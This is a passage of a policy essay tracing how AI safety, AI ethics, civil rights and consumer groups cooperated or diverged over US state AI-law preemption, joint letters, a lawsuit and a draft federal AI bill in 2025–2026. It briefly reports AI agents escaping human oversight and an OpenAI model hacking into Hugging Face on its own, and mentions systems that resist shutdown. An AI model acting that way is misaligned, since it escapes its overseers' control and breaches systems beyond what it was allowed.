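The moratorium had a real chance of becoming law. The House passed the budget bill by a single vote, and Republicans needed only a simple majority in the Senate because they were using reconciliation, a procedure for budget measures. Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband grants so that it would count as a budget matter. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new money would have had to suspend their AI laws. According to Obsolete, they would also have risked their share of an existing $42.5 billion programme.

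Senate Democrats were expected to vote together, so opponents needed four Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal of the likely rebels. On 27 June Encode and the children's groups sent another letter with more than 140 organisations. According to Encode AI (2025), Blackburn shared it the next day and spoke of high-school students victimised by AI-generated sexual images.

Blackburn and Cruz then agreed on a five-year moratorium that would exempt laws protecting children and performers. On the evening of 29 June, Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium* why the exemption would probably fail. It covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn wanted to save the ELVIS Act, a law in her own state of Tennessee that protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. But the act's burden falls almost entirely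 on AI companies, so the exemption might not have covered it.

Arnold and Bullock wrote their analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Advocacy groups took it to the Senate leadership the next day, and the signers of the 30 June letter used the same argument. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and helped lead an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025). Thom Tillis cast the only vote against it. Even Cruz voted for it, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

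The margin exaggerates the opposition's strength. Neil Chilson, who had promoted the moratorium at the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that Senate leaders arranged the vote to reunite Republicans after Blackburn changed her mind, and that they had intended it to be 100 to 0. He called the outcome "a really close win for opponents of the moratorium". Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look small, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI risk who welcomed the moratorium's defeat, accepted his explanation in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. The explanation also fits the earlier count, in which a handful of Republicans would decide the matter.

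Mowshowitz was less pleased with the debate. He thought the decisive opposition came from Republicans worried about big technology companies, children, copyright and bias against conservatives. He wrote that almost nobody mentioned existential or catastrophic risk, although he presumed such worries had some influence behind the scenes. His account is a good description of what persuaded Blackburn, but it is a little too sweeping. Signers of Demand Progress' letter mentioned biological weapons, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines".

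Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reaches a similar judgement. It gives Encode, ARI and LawAI much of the credit for changing Blackburn's mind, but considers the result more a victory for opponents of big technology companies than for AI safety. Its writer bet that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Nobody can test that guess, but it is plausible because Blackburn had been ready to accept a moratorium once she thought children and performers were safe.

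People from AI safety worked hard to protect children and recording artists, though this was not their own priority. Mowshowitz saw nothing dishonest in this, since opponents of a bad bill can fairly point to all its faults. On the night that mattered most, safety groups' most useful partners were children's advocates and conservatives, and the argument that worked left out algorithmic discrimination.

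### The defence bill and the December order

Preemption soon came up again. On 23 July, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, Demand Progress sent Trump a letter with nearly the same text and signers as the June letter. Encode signed again, but ARI did not, perhaps because the new letter's position was broader. In June the signers had declared themselves united against "this provision", but in July they opposed preemption of state AI laws in general, which ARI had never done. Haykel's paper described preemption as "not necessarily harmful" and as potentially helpful to small companies, because it would give them one set of rules, provided that Congress replaced the protections it removed.

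In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on 18 November, while a draft executive order against state AI laws was already circulating, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). The next day more than 250 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025).

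All 143 organisations from the 25 June letter signed again except ARI, the Center for American Progress Action Fund and the California chapter of the National Organization for Women. New signatories included the AI Now Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had been running advertisements about AI aimed at both left and right. Many of the parents' groups from the children's letters also joined. The letter kept the wording on discrimination and biological weapons almost unchanged, so it was the broadest letter of the year to name a danger from each field.

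By then the safety field also had an enacted law to defend, SB 53, which covers transparency for frontier models and which Governor Newsom had signed in September. LawAI explained that an exemption for "generally applicable" laws would probably not have protected SB 53, because the law imposes requirements specifically on AI companies. Yet neither ARI nor FLI signed the November letter, though ARI was still fighting the proposal by other means. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* publicised a protest by state legislators from both parties.

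On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and leftists such as Bernie Sanders. It did not mention civil rights or AI ethics groups, although dozens of civil rights organisations had signed the November letter. The writer, who follows AI safety closely, apparently found Bannon's opposition more visible than their signatures.

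The same day, a coalition of whistleblower advocates rejected the idea of giving up state authority over AI in return for a federal bill to protect AI employees who report dangers. The coalition supported the bill but considered it "in no way a fair exchange" (Transparency International U.S., 2025). It argued that if Congress suspended the state laws, employees would have fewer violations to report and fewer enforcement agencies willing to act. Turning down something the advocates wanted in order to keep other people's protections is a greater sacrifice than signing a letter, though they are not a reliable stand-in for AI safety researchers.

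Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in the second week of December. A draft of the order had proposed an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge those laws in court. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference, said the signed order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funding while making "hollow carveouts". An executive order cannot erase a state law, but states now had to consider the cost of defending one. Joint letters had twice helped to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws, but they had less influence on a president who didn't need anyone's vote. Demand Progress continued to organise them in 2026, when more than 130 groups opposed a preemption bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

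### Why the groups signed together

The signers' stated motive was the loss of state laws, not attacks on their fields. They did not complain about the campaign against fairness research or Vance's mockery of safety in any of the six letters in the table. The signers of Demand Progress' letter even cited the Trump administration in their support, arguing that preemption contradicted a White House memo on protecting the public when federal agencies use "high impact" AI.

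Some of the signers had been allies before the backlash. SEIU and the National Organization for Women, both on Demand Progress' lists, had backed SB 1047. The change in 2025 was that DAIR and Data & Society signed alongside safety groups. The backlash may have made that easier, since the administration was hostile to both, but the moratorium explains the timing better. Demand Progress gathered its 142 signatures within days of the committee vote, but about three months after Vance's speech in Paris.

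Kak did see a wider change. In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, she said public anxiety about AI was "creating solidarities that maybe didn't exist before." She was describing worries shared by "people of all classes" and a more diverse coalition for regulation. She did not mention a reconciliation with AI safety or attribute the change to the government's attacks. Kak also named the limit of any alliance built on opposition. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she said, adding that the harder question was what they did want.

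In July 2025, after the Senate vote, Common Sense Media, Encode and their partners wrote to congressional leaders to oppose any revival of the moratorium, and this time they set out what "AI safety" should mean. They asked for audits and for tests of models before and after release, which safety researchers had long wanted. They also asked for a right to an explanation and to human review when AI makes important decisions about education, health care or employment, a familiar demand from AI ethics. The AI Now Institute signed the letter, but ARI, FLI, DAIR and Data & Society did not.

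## Shared demands: declarations, letters and lawsuits from July 2025 to late 2026

Between July 2025 and November 2026, groups that had fought federal bans on state AI laws set out what they wanted instead. Safety groups worked steadily with the consumer and democracy groups, some of which came to endorse strong claims about catastrophic risk. AI ethics institutes and civil rights organisations mostly made their demands in separate documents.

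### The People's AI Action Plan

In July 2025, shortly before the White House released its AI Action Plan, more than 90 organisations launched a People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute called it a "direct counter-weight" to President Trump's AI agenda. The organisations wanted good jobs, clean air, affordable energy, safe online spaces for children and relief from technology monopolies. They said that AI systems routinely violated people's rights in immigration and policing. They argued that teachers, workers, parents and the communities most affected should decide where to use AI and should be able to rule some systems out.

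The coalition left the detailed policies to its members, whose work ranged from labour to climate. The plan was therefore more a statement of common cause than a negotiated programme, and organisations committed themselves to little by joining it.

Data & Society, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, joined the coalition. So did civil rights groups such as Color Of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and unions including SEIU. No AI safety group joined, although Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had signed Demand Progress' letter against the moratorium weeks earlier, alongside several coalition members. It is unclear whether safety groups declined or the organisers never asked them.

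At the launch, the members accused the administration of creating a "false choice between safety and innovation", so they did not oppose safety itself. But they did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

These groups were openly organising against the Trump administration, but they objected to its generosity to the technology industry and did not mention its attacks on fairness research. Their response strengthened AI ethics' ties with unions and environmental groups, but not with AI safety.

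### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The signers wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

FLI listed some of the first signers beside a later press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. None of those listed was known for work in AI ethics.

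The statement therefore had supporters from left and right, but its only demand came from the safety field. People can easily mistake an alliance across party lines for one across research fields, especially when the signers are famous.

### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sought a longer list of demands at a meeting of about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel. The meeting ran from 26 to 28 January, according to FLI's online programme, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reported that guests learned who else was coming only when they walked into the room.

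FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that companies tended to dominate such events through their size and money. This was a change from FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, which produced principles for AI research that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed. It also removed one objection from critics in AI ethics, who had long complained that technology executives had too much say in debates about catastrophic risk.

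The programme lists participants from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Civil liberties and ethics organisations were also represented to at least some extent, as the programme lists staff from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Black in AI Safety and Ethics.

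In its programme entry, Demand Progress considered everyone worried about AI to be on the same side, whatever their reasons, and called the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety "counterproductive for both sides". Few participants in any of these coalitions addressed the quarrel so directly. Demand Progress belongs to neither field, and its remark suggests that the tensions were still noticeable a year after the backlash began.

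The guests agreed with surprising ease. Nguyen reported that 94 per cent of them approved even the least popular point. But they may have had little influence over the wording. FLI wrote the preamble, which is identical in the programme and the published declaration, and the principles hardly differ either. Some of the negotiation took place earlier, at workshops and in conversations with people such as Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped with the draft but could not travel to New Orleans.

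### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI released the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. Its 33 principles cover much more than the superintelligence statement did. The seven on human control repeat the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence and also call for off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Others deal with monopolies, children's attachment to chatbots, privacy, and the legal liability of companies and their executives.

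None of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination. The drafters did write at length about the ethics field's other main concern, who holds power over AI systems. They opposed bailouts for AI companies and undue industry influence over regulation, and wanted democratic consent to major changes in work. A reader from the AI Now Institute would agree with much of this. The principle closest to the subject of bias is probably "failure transparency", which would let people find out why an AI system had harmed them and who was responsible. A job applicant whom a program had unfairly rejected could use such a right, though the drafters did not give that example.

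The organisations that endorsed the declaration included safety groups such as Encode, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, consumer and democracy groups such as Public Citizen and Common Cause, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The conservative endorsers were the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society, the ACLU, EPIC and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights did not endorse it.

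The ACLU and EPIC both had staff on the programme in New Orleans, so they must have known about the declaration, but their failure to endorse it is not evidence that they opposed it. The Heritage Foundation was also on the programme and did not endorse it either. Endorsing meant accepting all 33 principles at once, so an organisation could like most of them and still decline. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the text but added that parts of it, including those on liability, needed more work.

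A few endorsers did come from the ethics side. The Center for AI and Digital Policy signed as an organisation, but its founder, Marc Rotenberg, had already signed FLI's pause letter in 2023, so his support was not new. The signature of Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the Signal Foundation, is more interesting, although she signed as an individual and the institute did not sign.

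At least nine organisations belonged to the People's AI Action Plan and also endorsed the declaration. They included Public Citizen, the Demand Progress Education Fund, the American Federation of Teachers, TechEquity and the Tech Oversight Project. None of the nine was a safety group or an AI ethics research institute. People in the two fields could therefore be connected through a group such as Public Citizen without ever dealing with each other.

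Participants cited the government as a reason for organising. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Nguyen that the US government had been the only institution able to put meaningful limits on AI companies, and that it now backed those companies. Weingarten said that if the government would not act, people would have to force it to. Both comments support the idea that Trump's policies pushed groups together. But Aguirre and Weingarten were talking about deregulation, and neither mentioned officials' attacks on safety or fairness research.

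### Looking for allies on the right

Humans First, which also endorsed the declaration, grew out of a Center for AI Safety project. In March 2026 it brought left-wing and right-wing activists together in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump ally. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the original plan was "a great idea" in theory, but that the left and the right worked too differently.

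In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Many safety researchers share this demand. FLI also worked with Republicans, announcing a partnership on 9 March with Ron DeSantis's government in Florida to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions.

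Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so safety groups had a practical reason to seek Republican allies. Campaigning against racial bias in algorithms, a subject that Trump's order on "woke AI" had treated as ideology, would have made some of those allies hard to keep. This is a likely reason for leaving discrimination out of the declaration, though none of the organisers gave it. If so, the backlash pulled part of the safety field away from AI ethics.

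Safety groups also worked with organisations outside the right. In April, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 partners wrote to Democratic members of Congress, asking them to reject an endorsement from Leading the Future, an industry-backed political spending group (*Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, 2026). The partners included organisations for children's online safety, disability rights and AI safety. The coalition objected to the spending group's ties to Trump and its support for preemption. Disability rights and AI safety groups seldom appear on the same list in this period, so the letter is a small sign of contact between them, although a third party again organised it.

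### What civil rights groups asked for

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and its partners set out their own programme on 16 July, when they wrote to a commission of House Democrats on AI and the economy. They wanted any comprehensive AI law to be founded on civil rights, with mandatory bias testing, data protection, strong enforcement and no preemption.

They also asked Congress to write disparate-impact liability into statute. Under this rule, an organisation can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This matters for AI because a hiring program can reject far more women than men without being instructed to, and proving intent in such a case would be nearly impossible.

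In a separate statement, published by the Economic Policy Institute in 2026, labour groups accused the administration of serving "tech oligarchs" and defended the states' authority to protect their residents. By then almost everyone opposed preemption, but each group added different demands of its own.

### The Senate letter of 16 September 2026

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders to say what such a law should contain.

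The signers made three main demands, which they described as the least they would accept. The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI. Independent evaluators should examine models, and audits should be compulsory. Finally, Congress should set a minimum level of protection and leave the states free to go further.

They justified these demands with the events of that summer, when AI agents had escaped human oversight and whistleblowers had come forward. They wrote that the most advanced systems now presented "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen all signed that statement, although the word "existential" alone had been enough to cause a dispute in 2023. Demand Progress' 2025 letters had barely mentioned such risks.

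Eight of the 20 organisations that signed work mainly on AI safety: the Alliance for Secure AI, ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, FLI, Humans in Control and the Secure AI Project. Nine are consumer, democracy or similar campaign groups, such as Issue One and Public Knowledge. The other three, Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies, focus on children, young people or families. The individual signers included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. No union, major civil rights organisation or AI ethics institute signed.

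At least four of the 20 had also signed Demand Progress' letter of 25 June 2025: the safety groups Encode and ARI, Economic Security Project Action, and Demand Progress itself, which now signed as Demand Progress Action. FLI had signed none of Demand Progress' letters in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety had signed none of that year's main letters against preemption, but in September 2026 FLI and the centre's political arm signed with Demand Progress. DAIR, Data & Society and the Leadership Conference had signed in June 2025 but did not sign in September 2026.

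This suggests that safety groups and consumer groups had grown closer, but that the ethics side had not joined them. However, the two letters had different purposes. In 2025 every group had a reason to sign because all of them stood to lose state laws. The 2026 signers asked for a federal law on frontier models, a subject on which civil rights groups have less to say. Ten of the 20 signers had also endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration (counting sister organisations as one), so part of this coalition already existed.

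The letter doesn't mention discrimination, and its subject only partly explains why. Near the end, the signers said that whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots also deserved Congress's attention. They could have added bias testing there without weakening their main argument. The letter overlapped little with the civil rights letter of July.

| Subject | Civil rights letter, July 2026 | Senate letter, September 2026 |
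|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory tests for bias | Independent safety evaluations and mandatory audits |
| Legal duties | Disparate-impact liability, privacy protections | Binding government safety standards for advanced AI |
| Workers | Help for those whom AI disrupts most | Not mentioned |
| State laws | No preemption language | A federal minimum that states can exceed |

The demands nearly match only in the last row. If Congress had followed the Senate letter, states could have kept laws like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. The safety groups would then have helped protect laws the ethics field cares about, though they did not mention them. They also had their own reasons to protect state laws, since California's SB 53 was one.

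The letter had little time to influence the Senate talks. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether negotiators could introduce a bill before the November election.

### Demands on candidates

A month before the election, Guardrails Action wrote to politicians, threatening "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, according to Gold (2026) in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. The threat was credible because an allied group, Guardrails Alliance, was about to spend money against industry-backed candidates in both parties, as Curi (2026) reported the same day in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

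Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* describes the group as a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers, and progressives who have spent decades working on corporate power and civil rights. Hardly any other organisation in this period named people from AI safety and from the civil rights movement as parts of one membership. The description is the campaign's own and names kinds of people instead of organisations, so it is better evidence of ambition than of an existing alliance. Still, the founders evidently thought that progressive voters would find the combination natural.

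### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A court case also involved concerns from both fields. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. AI ethics has long dealt with surveillance, and people in both fields worry about weapons that kill without human oversight.

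Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a legal brief, according to Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*. A letter quoted in the same report urged company leaders to "stand together" and refuse the Pentagon's demands on both surveillance and autonomous killing. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman did not sign the brief but called the government's decision "very bad".

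The letter combined the two concerns without apparent difficulty. However, its supporters were employees of AI companies backing a competitor against the government. They may have cared about both concerns without belonging to either field, so the case is better evidence of opinion inside the companies than of relations between the fields.

### The lawsuit to freeze new models

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

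The plaintiffs relied on a California law against unfair competition. They argued that the companies were endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. To show that they had been harmed themselves, they said the threat from AI had forced them to divert resources from planned work. They also described AI as a product that "could kill us all" and warned of a permanent loss of control over systems as capable as people.

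Filing a lawsuit together is far better evidence of an alliance than signing the same statement, because a lawsuit takes money, lawyers and months or years of work, and the plaintiffs have to agree on every claim. The plaintiffs in this case were an AI safety group, a consumer organisation and a children's organisation. No AI ethics or civil rights group was a plaintiff.

The table follows some of the main organisations through four of the documents, treating sister organisations as one.

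| Organisation | People's AI Action Plan | Pro-Human Declaration | Senate letter | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer and democracy** | | | | |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand Progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tech Oversight Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **AI safety** | | | | |
| Alliance for Secure AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encode | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Yes | Yes | No |
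| **AI ethics and civil rights** | | | | |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | No | No | No |
| Data & Society | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights | Yes | No | No | No |

Public Citizen was the only organisation involved in all four, and its position changed over time. When the People's AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, Public Citizen's J.B. Branch spoke of harm to workers, consumers and communities. A year later, after an OpenAI model hacked into the AI company Hugging Face on its own, Branch said in Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the incident should end any illusion that voluntary industry schemes could replace government rules. By November, Public Citizen was citing biological weapons and cyberattacks in the title of its lawsuit announcement, *Coalition of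 Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026).

The incidents of 2026 explain this change better than the backlash does. Public Citizen had been criticising the Trump administration's AI policy since at least mid-2025, but it moved towards the safety field's arguments after AI systems began doing some of the things safety researchers had warned about. The signers of the Senate letter cited similar events.

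The plaintiffs in San Francisco went further than the 2023 pause letter, since they wanted a court to impose a halt on new models. People in AI ethics may find that remedy hard to support. The letter's critics wanted regulators to deal with systems already in use, and an order against new models would not affect the software that employers, landlords and police departments already have.

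## Bargaining over a federal AI law in 2026

AI safety groups gave up nothing by opposing preemption in 2025, because Congress had offered them nothing in exchange for accepting it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits, which safety groups had wanted for years. In exchange, it would have banned state laws on AI model development for three years, including some laws against discrimination. Safety groups could now get much of what they wanted by abandoning their partners from the year before.

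Obernolte had backed the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the bill, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a related model, Fable 5, and the company in effect had to withdraw it from the public. Bullock, who works at LawAI and calls himself "an AI safety guy", thought this improvised decision showed that the country urgently needed a proper law. People who shared his view had a reason to accept an imperfect deal quickly.

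### What the draft offered

The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and also dealt with jobs, schools and research. Its safety rules applied to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers with revenue above $50 million would have had to publish a report on each new frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

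Companies with revenue above $500 million would have had heavier duties, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. They would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have had to report serious incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The catastrophic risks included loss of control, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had left off the centre's list of tasks a year earlier.

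Each of these large companies would have had to hire a CAISI-licensed auditor within a year of the law taking effect, and every six months after that. The auditor would have checked whether the company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Companies would have had to hand over unredacted documents, and CAISI could have ordered extra audits after an incident.

Illinois has its own audit law for frontier developers, but Bullock expects it to work less well. Companies there will choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. The law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this. Under the federal draft, CAISI could have set conflict-of-interest rules and revoked licences. The draft would also have raised CAISI's authorised budget from $15 million to $100 million a year.

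A company that broke the rules would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, and state attorneys general could have sued alongside the federal government. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks these penalties may be weaker than those in New York and Illinois, where repeat violations can cost up to $3 million and a company may be fined separately for each violation on the same day.

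Bullock found a more serious gap. CAISI could punish a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but the draft set no clear penalty for ignoring a damning audit. Its whistleblower protection was also weak. It covered only employees who reported a violation of federal law, so an engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but legal experiment would have had no protection. Trahan's office told people it might fix both problems.

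### What states would have lost

The draft would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would have left in force laws on how people use AI and laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights and employment laws.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, federal rules would have replaced the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California would also have lost a law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of a law on watermarks.

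Bullock thinks courts would almost certainly also have blocked parts of a Texas law on child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, some California privacy rules on automated decisions, and Colorado's SB 189. SB 189 is a more business-friendly replacement for the Colorado AI Act, which civil rights groups had defended in 2025. Courts might have blocked state laws on children's chatbots too.

The bargain would have placed federal duties only on developers of the most powerful models, but it would have barred states from regulating the development of any model. A firm selling software to rank job applicants, for example, would probably have faced no federal safety rules, and states could not have regulated how it built that software.

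The line between development and use is hard to draw for such a product. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. Suppose that a hiring model recommends 40 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. A state could respond with any of three rules:

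- Employers must compare the two rates every year and stop using a model if the gap is too wide. This rule governs use, so it would have survived.
- The developer must run the same comparison before selling the model, and retrain it if the gap is too wide. Testing before release and retraining are both development, so this rule would have fallen.
- Employers may use only models whose developers ran the comparison before selling them. This rule is addressed to employers, but only a developer can do what it requires.

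Bullock's analysis suggests the third rule would probably have fallen too. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the ban in effect did that. A judge could reason the same way about a rule for employers that in effect regulated developers.

Some read the clause more narrowly. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, calls the preemption "extremely narrow". The Future of Privacy Forum considers it far narrower than the moratorium but expects disputes over laws that mix development with use. Bullock notes that no existing preemption law contains the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how courts would interpret it. States would have carried much of that risk, because a company that disliked a bias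 law could have sued and kept the state in court for much of the three years.

### The case for the trade, and the case against

Bullock supports the federal half of the deal because he thinks AI could create grave national-security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. He argues that only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to deal with risks of that size. He says Congress should start building an agency now because it cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months.

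He also points to the limits of state law. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety plans, but Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones document. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard for such plans.

This argument relies on the Commerce Department doing the job well. Bullock admits that Lutnick has shown little interest in AI safety, and CAISI lost its new leader in April after four days. Bullock answers that even a neglected law would give a future government powers it could use in an emergency. That is reasonable, but states would have lost their powers immediately.

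Obernolte and Trahan wanted a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups replied in an 18 June letter to congressional leaders that the patchwork "has not materialized", and that states had passed very few regulatory laws and had deliberately kept them consistent. The groups were largely right about frontier models. Bullock considers the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois substantially identical, although the Future of Privacy Forum found some differences. For example, New York and Illinois require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

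Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but he concluded that it was "net-negative as written". His main worry was that it would block future state laws. He expected that as models became more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, states would adopt rules that were politically impossible in 2026. The ban on state laws was due to end after three years, but he feared that Congress would leave the 2026 rules in place indefinitely.

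He also thought it politically foolish to get safety rules by overriding laws that parents and other powerful groups supported, since the safety rules did nothing for those groups. He preferred what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would replace state laws on frontier audits, transparency and incident reports with stronger federal rules on the same subjects and leave other state laws alone.

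### Who opposed it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had stopped signing Demand Progress' letters after June 2025, campaigned against the draft. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), ARI said it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework just because it didn't go far enough, but it objected to turning "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling.

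The list of harms in ARI's briefing starts with civil rights and ends with frontier risk. It argued that nobody can remove algorithmic discrimination from a finished product, because only the developer has the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. ARI added that victims often cannot prove discrimination without the developer's records.

ARI's first point is a little too strong, because an employer who discovers that a hiring model favours men can stop using it or give its scores less weight. Its point about proof is stronger. A rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, but a state could no longer have required the developer to test for bias before release and keep the results.

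ARI also said the draft contained "no substantive requirements for model safety". That understates the value of the audits, but it is consistent with Bullock's complaint that a company could ignore their findings.

ARI then held a press conference where speakers said any federal standard had to protect civil rights. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, apparently one of the speakers, as saying that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable." She warned that faulty AI systems would shut people out of jobs, housing, education and health care, and could wrongly send them to jail.

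The bill preserved general civil rights laws, as its sponsors could point out, but it did not replace the AI-specific rules that states might lose. Trahan's office summarised every section of the draft, and none dealt with algorithmic discrimination. One section ordered a study of whether officials had pressed AI companies to censor speech, a complaint familiar from the backlash.

ARI followed the press conference with a letter from more than 200 state legislators in 42 states. The legislators mentioned laws meant to keep developers from building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers, and predicted that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court to challenge laws it was never meant to cover.

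The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, took the same side. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the new federal rules were no reason to stop states from adopting their own protections, according to the news digest Your AI Reference (2026).

Consumer groups and unions were harsher. In Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), which announced the letter of 18 June, Colin McGlynn called the draft "a federal ban on state laws". In the announcement, Demand Progress mentioned neither the audits nor the exemption for laws on the use of AI. It named SEIU, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Consumer Federation of America among the signers, but no AI safety group or AI ethics institute. Others may have signed, but the announcement does not show that the two fields cooperated.

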